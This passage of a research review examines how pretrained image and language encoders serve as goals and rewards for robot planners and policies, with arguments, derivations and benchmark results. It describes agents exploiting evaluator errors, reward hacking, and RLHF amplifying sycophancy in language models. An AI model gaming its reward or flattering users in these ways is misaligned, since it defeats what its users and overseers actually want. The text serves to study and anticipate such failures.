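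Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on real robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. Given one goal image, the arm reached the pictured position in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. In one reaching example, the correct move was 0.1 along one axis, but the cost was lowest at about 0.05. A planner that minimized this cost would move about half the correct distance, then replan and cover more of the rest.

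Looking one step ahead isn't enough for picking up an object and putting it elsewhere. Assran and colleagues therefore gave the planner three goal images: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the object in place. The planner spent 4 steps on the first image, 10 on the second and 4 on the third. It succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 65% with the box. The box result is odd because the task includes grasping the box, which succeeded less often when tested alone. The extra goal images may partly explain the difference. Whoever chose the three images had already done a substantial part of the planning by working out the order of the subtasks.

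Speed is one practical reason to plan with embeddings. The comparison system in these tests, which planned with the video-generation model Cosmos, needed four minutes per action even with a tenth as many samples. At that rate, a single pick-and-place attempt would take over an hour.

### Looking like the goal and being close to it

Latent distance measures how much two images differ in a particular encoder's latent space. A planner's cost would ideally measure how many steps remain, which can be very different. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) studies this difference in a simple world where a ball has to pass through a doorway to reach the other side of a wall.

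Suppose the wall runs along $x=32$ with a doorway at $y=30$, as in their standard layout, and the goal is at (36, 10). We treat the wall as a thin line and the doorway as a point.

| Position of the ball | Straight-line distance to goal | Shortest route to goal |
|---|---|---|
| (28, 10), across the wall from the goal | 8 | about 41 |
| (32, 30), in the doorway | about 20 | about 20 |

A picture of the ball just across the wall from the goal looks more like the goal image than one of the ball in the doorway, even though the ball in the doorway has only half as far to travel. If the encoder's distances roughly follow the ball's position in the image, a planner that looks only a few steps ahead will keep the ball pressed against the wall.

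To check whether real encoders behave like this, Mylonas and Spyropoulos rendered the ball at every permitted position and computed the distance from each image to the goal image. They used no world model, so prediction errors could not have affected the result. They tested DINOv2 and I-JEPA, an image encoder from the same family as V-JEPA. With both, the cost was often informative near the goal, but further away it could be low on the wrong side of the wall or fail to decrease towards the doorway.

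Planning further ahead helps if the plan is long enough to get through the doorway and reach a lower cost on the other side. But the number of possible action sequences grows quickly with length, and the world model's errors accumulate. An intermediate goal image, such as a picture of the ball in the doorway, avoids these problems by giving the planner a nearby target. Another solution is to change how distance is measured.

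### Training distances to count steps

Value-Implicit Pre-training (VIP), the method of Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, trains an image encoder so that the distance between the embeddings of a frame and the goal reflects the number of steps left. It learns from first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks. Training treats the last frame of a video clip as the goal $g$ and assigns a penalty of 1 to every step before it. The value of a frame is then minus the discounted number of steps remaining. VIP estimates this value as the negative distance between the embeddings of the frame and $g$, rather than with the usual separate network, so training the value function also trains the encoder.

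Let $d(o)$ be the distance between the embeddings of frame $o$ and goal $g$, let $o_0$ be the first frame of the stretch, and let $o'$ be the frame that follows $o$. In the form that Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) give in *LIV*, the loss for one goal is

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(o_0)\big]+\log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(1+\gamma d(o')-d(o)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training data. The term on the left pulls the first frame towards the goal. The term on the right is large when a frame is too close to the goal compared with the frame after it, so it pushes earlier frames outwards. The two forces should balance at roughly

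$$d(o)=1+\gamma d(o').$$

If this held exactly, a frame $n$ steps before the goal would be at distance $(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.98$, frames 10, 50 and 100 steps away would be at distances of about 9, 32 and 43. The distance can never exceed 50, so frames far from the goal become hard to tell apart.

The loss contains no actions, so VIP can learn from videos of people and then score a robot. Training aims to produce a distance that falls smoothly during successful behaviour. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues counted the "bumps" in recordings, where the distance rises from one frame to the next, and found far fewer with VIP than with the other encoders they tried. A planner can get stuck in front of a bump. In simulated kitchen tasks, a larger search raised the success rate to 44% with VIP but often lowered it with the other encoders.

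VIP can also guide a policy that learns from a fixed set of demonstrations. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues trained real robots to imitate about 20 demonstrations per task, giving more weight to actions that reduced the distance to the goal. This raised success at folding a towel from 2 in 10 attempts to 9 in 10. The policy had little opportunity to exploit the reward because it was still imitating actions a person had chosen.

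LIV extends VIP to goals in words. Ma, Liang and colleagues consider replacing the goal image's embedding in the VIP loss with a sentence's embedding. They prove that if a video consists only of its last frame repeated, this loss is the same as a CLIP-style contrastive loss, up to constants. Their final method therefore combines the VIP loss for image goals with a contrastive loss that matches each video's last frame to its description. They start from CLIP's weights and train on 90,000 annotated video segments of people in kitchens. A robot can then compare its camera image with either a picture or a sentence in a single latent space.

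This final loss, however, trains the order of frames directly only for image goals. A language goal reflects that order only if its embedding is close to those of the right last frames.

Step counts learned from video also depend on what the people in the video were doing. *VLD* (Milikic, Patel and Frey, 2025) trains a network to predict, from a current image and a goal image, how many steps separate them. When the network was trained only on real-world video, much of it of people walking around, it predicted nearly the same number for every pair. The paper attributes this to people often walking without a goal. Adding simulated walks along the shortest path to an object fixed the problem. VIP's distances only weakly matched the order of frames from indoor navigation, perhaps partly because VIP was designed for manipulation.

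Another limitation of a distance between two separately computed embeddings is that it is the same in both directions, even though the number of steps needed to get from one state to the other often isn't. For example, a robot can knock a mug off a cabinet in one movement but needs many to put it back. More training data cannot remove this limitation. Milikic and colleagues avoid it with a network that treats the current image and the goal image differently.

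Mylonas and Spyropoulos keep the encoder and world model fixed and train a small network to adjust the embeddings just before the planner compares them. They start the ball close to the goal, where the original distance usually works, and record successful runs. The small network learns to give later images in these runs a lower cost than earlier ones. They then move the starting positions further out and repeat, which greatly improved planning across the wall. However, the adjusted cost requires successful runs in each new kind of task, so a single goal image is no longer enough to specify one.

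### Letting a model choose the goal image

A user may not have a picture of the finished task. In Zakharov and Whiteson's *GoalLadder* (2025), the user describes the goal in a sentence, and a vision-language model searches the agent's own observations for a suitable goal image. After an episode, the model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compares each of some new images with the best image found so far. Any new image it judges closer to the described goal joins a small pool of candidates.

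The model makes mistakes, so GoalLadder doesn't rely on single comparisons. It keeps comparing pairs of candidates and gives each one an Elo rating, as in chess. If candidates $i$ and $j$ have ratings $e_i$ and $e_j$, the expected score of $i$ is

$$E_i=\frac{1}{1+10^{(e_j-e_i)/C}},$$

where $C$ sets how much a difference in rating matters. With the usual chess value of 400, a candidate that is 200 points ahead has an expected score of 0.76. Its rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected result, so one wrong answer has a limited effect and later comparisons can correct it.

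Every 5,000 steps, the top-rated image becomes the goal, and the program recalculates the rewards for all stored experience. The reward is the negative distance to this image in the latent space of a VAE trained on the agent's observations. GoalLadder uses a prompted model to choose the goal and a latent distance to pursue it, and only the prompted model has pretrained knowledge. The agent's success rate averaged about 95% over two classic control tasks and five robot tasks from Meta-World, compared with about 45% for the best competing method. These results are good evidence for the combination, but not direct evidence for using distances between pretrained embeddings.

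The design changes how an agent could exploit the score. The vision-language model doesn't grade every step, so the policy cannot search for small increases in the grade. But if the agent produces an image that the model repeatedly misgrades as success, that image can become the goal, and the agent will then learn to reproduce it. Zakharov and Whiteson also note that the method assumes a single image can show whether the task is done, and that visual similarity may be a poor measure of progress.

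### What a picture fixes and a sentence leaves open

A goal image of the open drawer also specifies the arm, the objects on the cabinet, the lighting and the camera's position. The costs in DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC weight every patch equally, so irrelevant details can easily outweigh relevant ones.

Suppose the goal image shows an open drawer that covers 8 of the 196 patches in a DINOv2 grid and a robot arm that covers 25. Each patch that doesn't match the goal image adds 1 to the cost. If the drawer is closed but the arm is in the pictured pose, the cost is 8. If the drawer is open but the arm is somewhere else, the cost is about 50, because 25 patches lack the arm and another 25 contain it when they shouldn't. A planner that minimizes this cost would therefore choose to leave the drawer closed. Real patch vectors also reflect their surroundings, so the cost would not be an exact count of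 mismatched patches, but small objects would still affect it less than large ones.

Benchmarks can hide this problem by making the irrelevant details part of the task. In the DINO-WM version of Push-T, success requires both the block and the pusher to match the goal image. In DINO-WM's arm-reaching task, the whole arm has to match, whereas the original task required only the tip to reach the target. These are reasonable tests of planning precision, but they are less informative about how well a planner would serve a user who wants the drawer open and doesn't care where the arm ends up.

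A shift in the camera causes a similar problem. Each patch in the DINO-WM setup is 14 pixels wide, so if the camera shifts the image by that much, everything lands in a neighbouring patch and the cost rises even though nothing in the room has moved. V-JEPA 2-AC is also sensitive to camera position because it has to infer from the image which way the arm will move. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well throughout their experiments. GoalLadder largely avoids these mismatches because its goal images come from the agent's own camera.

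A sentence has the opposite weakness of specifying too little. "Open the middle drawer" rightly leaves the arm and the lighting unspecified, but it also omits how far to open the drawer, whether the other drawers must stay shut and whether the mug on top may fall. A person would infer most of this without thinking. A picture can specify all three if the camera can see the drawers and the mug, but neither the picture nor a plain distance to it indicates which details matter to the user.

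## Arguments that pretrained features make goals more or less robust

Neither a sentence nor a picture specifies which details of a goal matter, so the goal's robustness depends heavily on which differences the encoder preserves. There are arguments that pretraining makes goals more robust, and arguments that it leaves plenty for an agent to exploit. Most of them lead to testable predictions.

### Broad data and a frozen encoder

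A hand-written rule covers only the situations its designer thought of. An encoder pretrained on hundreds of millions of captioned photographs has had to distinguish drawers from doors in many kitchens and lighting conditions, so a reward based on it may still work in a kitchen its user never considered.

*SpaceVLM* (2025) supports this with the observation that CLIP embeds images of each kind of thing in a compact region, well separated from the others, so a single similarity threshold can determine whether a new image belongs to the concept. If "open drawer" had such a region, an agent could pass the threshold only by producing an image inside it, and most such images would show an open drawer. However, the evidence comes from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs sorted into 100 classes such as kinds of animal and vehicle, so it doesn't show that "middle drawer open" and "top drawer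 open" have separate regions.

Another argument is that the encoder learns its features before the agent exists, so nothing about the agent's situation shaped the encoder's errors, and any false positives are accidental. This is reassuring about how common false positives will be at the start of training. It is less reassuring about the end, because once the agent finds an accidental error, exploiting it earns as much reward as exploiting any other.

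Freezing the encoder adds the stronger guarantee that an image keeps the same embedding throughout training. If the encoder kept learning along with the agent, and its loss favoured short distances to the goal, it could minimise that loss by giving every image the goal's embedding. Even with a more sensible loss, the agent's behaviour would determine which images the encoder learned from.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey mainly about language models, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list this kind of mutual adaptation as one of three causes of reward hacking. They argue that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up with stable shared blind spots. Freezing the encoder stops the evaluator from adapting, but the policy still adapts to the encoder. A false positive that the policy finds remains for the rest of training, whereas retraining the evaluator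 on the policy's failures might have removed it.

Rocamonde and colleagues are optimistic for a different reason. They attribute the failures they saw to known weaknesses of current models, such as poor spatial reasoning, and expect larger models to overcome most of them. But they also think the risk of a misspecified reward grows as tasks get more complex. They recommend monitoring agents independently of the reward, and leave robustness to optimization pressure for future work.

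### Pointing to a concept the model already has

AI alignment researchers have debated a more ambitious version of the same argument. In the post *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth asks whether a system trained only to predict the world might already contain a usable concept of human values. If so, people would only have to point to that concept.

A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about the trees, but someone who wanted to use "tree" as a target would still have the difficult task of specifying which patterns of molecules count as trees. Neural networks seem to make this easier, because many of them represent trees with a single neuron or direction in their internal activity, even though nobody designed them to.

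Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept summarizing the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. A tree's exact bark pattern makes no predictable difference at a distance, so a network with limited capacity benefits from dropping it and keeping the summary. Wentworth gives a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a similarly simple representation of human values.

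The next step is to train a second system on human feedback, with access to the first. Feedback is never a perfect measure of what people want. But if the concept is already available, the second system can easily use it to predict the feedback, so it might rely on the real concept and never learn the flaws in the measurement. This requires feedback that is good enough to single out the concept but too noisy for the system to learn how people produced it. Wentworth isn't sure that any data meet both conditions. He puts the chance of success at 10–20% even if the simple representation exists, and at about 10% overall.

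An open drawer is a far easier concept than human values, so the argument should be more likely to hold here. VLM-RM's prompt is a simple pointer, because a sentence specifies a direction in the latent space. Trained reward models are closer to Wentworth's second system, and they face the same difficulty with data. Robometer, for example, trains on videos that run backwards or show the wrong task so that it doesn't learn to simply count frames.

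Wentworth's argument is about prediction, so it also depends on what the first system learned to do. Predicting what happens next in a video of a kitchen may well require knowing which drawer is moving, while matching photographs to captions may not. The argument therefore seems to favour V-JEPA 2 over CLIP.

*The Pointers Problem*, another post by Wentworth, explains why a pointer can pick out the wrong thing. People mostly care about things they infer, such as whether someone is happy, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. Those inferences can be wrong, since what looks like a smile may be a grimace. The post imagines an AI that learns what people want by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. It might learn that they want atrocities kept out of the news. Similarly, a robot's user wants an open drawer, but the reward is computed from a picture of the drawer.

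Steven Byrnes has proposed pointing to a concept inside the agent. Developers would find the activity in the agent's world model that corresponds to, say, human flourishing, and edit the agent's value function so that it rates thoughts involving that concept highly. On this view the agent has no reason to deceive itself, because it would judge a plan to acquire false beliefs about flourishing by its present values, and the plan involves no actual flourishing. Byrnes's *My AGI safety research* (2025) still lists the idea as one of two "sketchy" plans. For example, the activity that developers find might represent people talking about flourishing rather than flourishing itself, or the concept might no longer have a clear meaning in situations unlike those the agent learned from.

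V-JEPA 2-AC resembles this plan in that it scores the predictions of its own world model, but its goal is the embedding of a picture. If it could hold a photograph of the open drawer in front of the camera, and its world model predicted the result correctly, holding up the photograph would score very well. An agent of the kind Byrnes describes would presumably represent the photograph as a photograph rather than as an open drawer.

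### Searching for plans that an evaluator likes

The main objection to pointing through an evaluator is that the agent searches for highly rated plans rather than good ones. If the search covers enough plans, it will include some that the evaluator overrates, and the agent will prefer them whenever they score higher than plans that actually succeed. A better evaluator makes such plans rarer, but the search still selects for them. A follow-up post, also called *The Pointers Problem*, similarly argues that even with a perfect model of human judgement, optimizing for options that look good to humans is different from finding good ones.

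This objection applies more directly to planners than to trained policies. The cross-entropy method in DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC compares candidate plans and keeps those with the lowest cost. A policy trained with a CLIP reward does not use CLIP when it acts. The reward strengthened certain behaviours during training, but the policy need not contain anything that optimises for high similarity.

A small search space also makes goals more robust. V-JEPA 2-AC plans one short movement ahead, which leaves little room for elaborate plans that exploit errors in the learned evaluator. A robot with no demonstration to copy and no true reward still needs a way to choose between plans, and that probably requires a learned evaluator.

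### When two states give the same image

The simplest argument against pretrained rewards needs no assumptions about what the encoder learned. Let $\psi(s)$ be the image that the camera produces in state $s$, $E$ the encoder and $g$ the goal. The reward then has the form

$$R(s)=f\big(E(\psi(s)),\,g\big).$$

If $\psi(s_1)=\psi(s_2)$, then $R(s_1)=R(s_2)$, whatever $E$, $f$ and $g$ are. This holds for rewards based on cosine similarities, latent distances, prompted models or trained reward models, and a larger encoder doesn't change it.

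Suppose a robot has to put a mug in a drawer and close the drawer. Afterwards the camera shows a closed drawer and no mug, but it would show the same thing if the mug had fallen behind the cabinet.

Let $p$ be the fraction of times the camera shows this image that the task has really succeeded. A yes-or-no reward has to treat all those cases alike, so it is wrong in at least a fraction $\min(p,1-p)$ of them. If $p$ is 0.9 in recorded demonstrations, rewarding the image is wrong 10% of the time. But $p$ depends on what the agent does. If dropping the mug behind the cabinet is quicker, training could lower $p$ to 0.2, and the same reward would then be wrong 80% of the time.

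A model that takes video as input can avoid this error, because the mug's path is visible before the drawer closes. A second camera or a touch sensor also helps. But a video model still gives two executions the same score if their sampled frames are the same, whatever happened between those frames.

When two states produce similar but not identical images, a better encoder might help, because the information that distinguishes them is in the images. But the encoder has to preserve a very small difference. For example, images of a gripper just in front of a handle and on the handle may differ by only a few pixels if the gripper moves along the camera's line of sight.

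### What matching captions leaves out

The encoder can also lose information the camera recorded. CLIP is trained to choose the right caption from a batch, which doesn't require it to detect whether a robot has finished its task.

A simplified calculation shows how soon the incentive to learn more runs out. Suppose the right caption's similarity to an image exceeds that of every wrong caption by the same margin $m$. With 32,767 wrong captions and a temperature of 0.01, the probability of choosing the right one is

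$$\frac{1}{1+32767\,e^{-m/0.01}}.$$

This is about 0.40 for a margin of 0.1 and 0.9999 for a margin of 0.2, so larger margins add almost nothing. A photograph with the caption "opening a kitchen drawer" could reach a margin of 0.2 over captions about dogs and beaches whether the drawer was a third open or fully open. Representing that difference would then barely reduce the training loss.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the problem goes deeper than the training data. They list conditions that an ideal CLIP-like space should meet, and offer a proof that a space which represents basic image content correctly cannot also handle any one of three other things: which attribute belongs to which object, where objects are, and negation. Their proof first derives that the embedding of an image with two objects must be a combined sum of the embeddings of the separate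 objects. If attributes add up in the same way, a red cube with a blue block gives

$$\text{red}+\text{cube}+\text{blue}+\text{block},$$

and a blue cube with a red block gives the same total.

The proof assumes more than its conditions require. The conditions are inequalities; for example, an image of a cube must be more similar to "cube" than to "mug". To get an exact sum, Kang and colleagues assume that an image's embedding is as similar as possible to the objects it shows and as dissimilar as possible to all others. An embedding slightly away from that optimum could still satisfy the inequalities and give the two scenes slightly different embeddings. The argument therefore gives better reason to expect such differences to be small than to conclude that they must be zero.

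One of the conditions is that images of the same object in different arrangements should be closer to each other than to images of other objects. This gives *SpaceVLM* its compact regions and helps with recognizing a cabinet. But it also places the cabinet with its middle drawer open near the cabinet with its top drawer open, and a reward for the drawer task depends on that difference.

Goals with restrictions depend on the model handling negation correctly. Kang and colleagues note that search engines based on CLIP return yellow coats for "not a yellow coat". Adding "without touching the top drawer" to a prompt could therefore raise the scores of images in which the top drawer is open.

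Kang and colleagues keep the pretrained encoders but replace the cosine similarity with a small trained network, which scores a map of similarities between every word of the text and every patch of the image. They report that this consistently improves on CLIP-like models across the benchmarks they tried, which suggests that part of the weakness comes from reducing each input to one vector. The argument from caption matching therefore applies mainly to rewards based on embedding similarity. It is weaker against latent distances computed over patches and against reward models trained on failed attempts, although their training data may lack examples of the failure that matters.

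### Selecting for errors

An encoder that is accurate on ordinary images may be inaccurate on the images an agent produces. Wang and colleagues argue that strong optimization pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score is least reliable. They also stress that any single score is a compressed summary, so very different behaviours can receive the same score. The policy can then settle on whichever behaviour is easiest.

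Choosing the best-scoring plan favours plans whose scores are too high by mistake, even when the images are familiar. Suppose all the plans are equally good, and each score includes an independent, normally distributed error. The best-scoring of 12 plans will on average have an error of about 1.6 standard deviations in its favour. For the best of 8,000, the number that V-JEPA 2-AC evaluates per action, the average is about 3.8. Real errors are not independent, because similar plans tend to share them, so the effective number of plans is smaller. But unfamiliar images would probably make the errors larger.

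A robot's body limits this kind of search. Someone trying to fool an image classifier can change individual pixels, but a robot can only move its joints and push objects around, so it can't produce many of the images that would score far too high. How much protection this gives depends on the task and on how much freedom the robot has.

### Which behaviours training makes more common

Training can increase failures that the starting policy already produces, so an agent's errors can grow even if it never reaches strange states. A short derivation shows which failures can increase this way.

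Many training methods keep the new policy close to the one it started from. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, meaning everything that happens in one attempt, and $r(\tau)$ its total reward. Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability of that trajectory under the starting policy. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right].$$

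The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is never negative, and it is 0 only when the two distributions are the same. A small $\beta$ penalizes this movement only weakly, so the optimization pressure is strong.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the solution for language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives it for whole trajectories. Define

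$$\pi^*(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_{\tau}\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(\tau)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}+\beta\log Z.$$

Substituting this into $J$ cancels the terms with $\pi_0$ and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*).$$

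The term with $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, so $J$ is highest when the remaining divergence is 0, meaning $\pi=\pi^*$. The ideal result of training is therefore the starting policy with each trajectory reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

Suppose a robot has to open the middle drawer. It succeeds in 17% of attempts, opens the wrong drawer in 14% and fails in some other way in 69%. A reward model gives these outcomes scores of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.2. The scores are invented, though the starting rates are close to those of a policy that Luo and colleagues trained. With $\beta=0.5$:

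| Outcome | Starting share | Score | Weight $e^{r/0.5}$ | Share × weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.17 | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.842 | 34% |
| Wrong object | 0.14 | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.627 | 25% |
| Other failure | 0.69 | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.029 | 41% |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 2.499 | 100% |

The success rate doubles, but the robot also opens the wrong drawer nearly twice as often, even though the reward model ranks the outcomes correctly, with success highest. Wrong-drawer attempts increase because they score well above the starting average of 0.38, which the many other failures pull down.

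As the pressure increases, an outcome's share grows while its score is above the current average. The next table shows the percentages of success, wrong object and other failure at several values of $\beta$, both with the scores above and with the top two swapped.

| $\beta$ | Success 0.80, wrong object 0.75 | Success 0.75, wrong object 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17 / 14 / 69 | 17 / 14 / 69 |
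| 1 | 25 / 20 / 56 | 24 / 21 / 56 |
| 0.5 | 34 / 25 / 41 | 31 / 28 / 41 |
| 0.1 | 66 / 33 / 1 | 42 / 57 / 1 |
| 0.02 | 94 / 6 / 0 | 9 / 91 / 0 |

With the correct ranking, wrong-object attempts peak at about 35% near $\beta=0.16$ and then decline. When the ranking is reversed, success rises and then collapses. Someone who stopped at $\beta=0.5$ could hardly tell the two cases apart, because the success rate would be higher in both.

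Rare behaviours can matter even more. If the starting policy also produces a glitch once in 1,000 attempts, and that glitch scores 1, it makes up only 0.3% of attempts at $\beta=0.5$ but 99% at $\beta=0.02$. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the same effect in language models that learn to agree with users' false beliefs. Under weak pressure, agreement grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Under strong pressure, a few very highly rated answers can reverse the direction of the change. The paper also proves a similar result for drawing several answers and keeping the best one, so the effect doesn't depend on training.

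The rule describes an ideal. There may be no policy that produces exactly the reweighted mix, since a policy controls the robot's actions but not chance events. The rule also gives zero probability to anything the starting policy never does, whereas real training can produce new behaviour. And it applies equally to hand-written rewards. A hand-written reward that measures the middle drawer's handle would give a low score to opening the top drawer, so training on it would make that failure rarer. Pretrained features help only if they also give low scores to the failures a particular robot tends to make.

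### Predictions that experiments can check

| Argument | Scores it concerns | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Broad human data | All scores from pretrained encoders | With everything else equal, replacing a pretrained encoder with one trained only on the robot's own images increases false positives, especially in new scenes |
| Freezing | Scores from a frozen encoder | Agents exploit the score more if the encoder keeps learning from their behaviour |
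| Concept already present | All scores from pretrained encoders | A simple trained readout of the frozen features can tell the middle drawer from the top one even where the plain similarity or distance cannot |
| Identical images | All scores from camera images | Changing the encoder doesn't remove the error, but adding a camera can |
| Caption matching | Mainly embedding-similarity rewards | False positives are concentrated among scenes with the right objects in the wrong arrangement or a half-finished state |
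| Selecting for errors | All, including latent distance costs | With the encoder fixed, a longer or wider search increases the score more than real success, and may eventually reduce success |
| Reweighting | Any reward used with a KL penalty | Under weak pressure, failures that score above the starting policy's average become more common, even if successes score higher still |

Several of these predictions can hold at once. For example, a pretrained encoder could produce fewer false positives than the alternatives, but still enough that a thorough search would find them.

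A test of the prediction about freezing should distinguish between the ways an encoder can keep learning. Training on whatever images the agent produces may make the encoder worse, while training on human-labelled failures may improve it. If only training on labelled failures reduced exploitation, that would support correcting the evaluator regularly rather than leaving it frozen.

The reweighting rule is unusual because experimenters can use it to predict a particular failure before any training. They run the starting policy, label each attempt by its real outcome, and compare the average scores for each outcome. Luo and colleagues did this with robot policies before training them.

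## Tests of reward models on recorded behaviour

Luo and colleagues' comparison of scores by outcome is one of a larger group of tests that don't involve training an agent. In these tests, researchers run a reward model on videos of robot attempts that people have already labelled and compare its scores with the labels.

These tests can show whether a reward model separates finished tasks from unfinished ones, and which kinds of failure it scores too highly. They can't show what a policy will learn to do when trained to maximize the score, because the videos contain only what an earlier policy or a person did. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. For example, a glitch that occurs once in 1,000 attempts can become the policy's main behaviour under strong optimization, but a random sample of 200 attempts would miss it about 82% of the time.

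### Four kinds of misleading video

Random samples also contain few of the subtler failures, such as a robot neatly placing an object in the wrong box. For this reason, Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K (November 2026), a benchmark of 1,117 videos in which real robots attempt 52 tasks. The robots were running learned policies, so the failures were not staged. Annotators marked when a robot completed or undid each part of a task, and a program turned these marks into a reference score over time, which falls when the robot undoes a part.

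Four suites of videos separate success from things that usually accompany it:

- **Motion without effect.** The robot wipes the table with an empty gripper, or presses a switch that doesn't flip.
- **Broken constraint.** The robot grasps and places smoothly, but uses the wrong object or destination, or skips a required step.
- **Lost achievement.** The robot completes part of the task and then undoes it, for example by knocking over the shelf on which it has just put a book.
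- **Missing view.** The camera doesn't show whether the robot succeeded.

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, of which 17 are trained reward models and 10 are prompted ones. None computes an embedding similarity or a latent distance, so the results don't directly apply to CLIP rewards or to planning costs.

The general-purpose models received two kinds of query. In a Sequence query, the model receives the whole video at one frame per second and must output a completion percentage for each frame. In a Pair query, it receives two frames one second apart and must classify the later one as closer to the goal or further from it.

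### Judging finished attempts

The best evaluators can usually pick out the most complete of several finished attempts at a task. In 28 tasks, the attempts differed in how much the robot had completed by the end. GPT-6.1 Sol, a prompted model, gave the most complete attempt the highest final score in 85% of these tasks. Flora-Rewarder, a trained model with 27 billion parameters, did so in 75%. Choosing at random would pick the most complete attempt in 44%.

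Final scores also work well as a filter. Of all the attempts, 47% were fully complete. In the tenth that each model scored highest, the share was 100% for Robometer, 93% for RoboReward and 87% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Any of the three could be used to select good demonstrations to imitate.

A filter can discard doubtful attempts, so it doesn't need to score every failure correctly. To test how models score failures, Liang and colleagues took 34 failed attempts from the first two suites and calculated the share that scored at least as high as the median complete attempt at the same task. They call this share false credit. The table compares it with three other measures, explained below. The general models' results come from Sequence queries.

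| Evaluator | Kind | Ranking of finished attempts (1 is perfect) | False credit | Detection of setbacks (F1) | Order correlation (VOC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Prompted | 0.695 | 6% | 0.366 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Prompted | 0.646 | 12% | 0.354 | 0.929 |
| TOPReward | Prompted | 0.081 | 56% | 0.182 | 0.379 |
| Flora-Rewarder | Trained | 0.572 | 3% | 0.252 | 0.915 |
| Robometer | Trained | 0.473 | 9% | 0.214 | 0.832 |
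| VLAC-Cut | Trained | 0.261 | 50% | 0.272 | 0.695 |
| Elapsed time only | Control | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1.000 |

Flora-Rewarder's 3% rate represents one video out of 34. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could be as high as 15%. Training a policy against the model would also change the mix of failures.

Yes-or-no judgements are harder than rankings. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources and tested 13 prompted or trained models on judging whether each attempt had succeeded. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model, a prompted Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77. The larger version of RoboReward reached only 0.62, although the smaller version had filtered attempts very well in RRM-Bench-1K. A yes-or-no reward needs a cut-off that works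 for every task and camera, while a filter only needs the top of its ranking to be right.

Models did well on FailBench when the outcome was clear from which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully in its hole, no model's accuracy exceeded 0.60. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to classify the attempt as a success, and false successes are the more dangerous error in a reward. Cropping the video to the relevant region raised the best model's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, so the small size of the decisive details seems to explain only part of the problem.

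### Detecting setbacks

A reward that an agent receives at every step should fall when the agent makes things worse. The reference score in RRM-Bench-1K changes in 17,381 one-second steps and falls in 1,702 of them. Liang and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well each evaluator detected these falls. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted falls that were real) with recall (the share of real falls that the evaluator predicted).

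No evaluator did this reliably. From a single camera, the best result was 0.366, for GPT-6.1 Sol with Sequence queries. Of the falls it predicted, 74% were real, but it found only 24% of the real falls. With Pair queries it found 36%, but about two thirds of its predicted falls were false. The best trained model with one camera, VLAC-Cut, reached 0.272, with precision and recall both near 27%. RoboReward found 4% of the falls, because its five-grade scale is too coarse to register most changes.

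Some setbacks are much harder to detect than others. General-purpose models predicted a fall considerably more often after a drop or a failed release than overall, but hardly more often than usual after a robot put something in the wrong place. With Sequence queries, they found at most 6% of the falls that followed a misplacement. Unlike a dropped mug, a mug placed neatly in the wrong drawer looks like success unless the model compares the drawer with the instruction. Several trained models, including Robometer, did better on misplaced objects, but none found more than half of these falls.

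Another test scores the same video against two instructions. For example, if a robot has put away one of two objects, it has completed an instruction that mentions only that object, but not the instruction to put away both. General-purpose models gave the completed instruction the higher score in 68–90% of such comparisons. VLAC-Cut did so in 39%, and the four versions of Robo-Dopamine, another trained model, in 29–38%. The trained models' scores apparently depended more on how the execution looked than on whether it met the instruction.

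The trained models also differed on falls from lost achievements. Robometer predicted 55% of these falls and VLAC-Cut only 15%, even though VLAC-Cut was better at detecting falls in general. These falls all came from seven attempts, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

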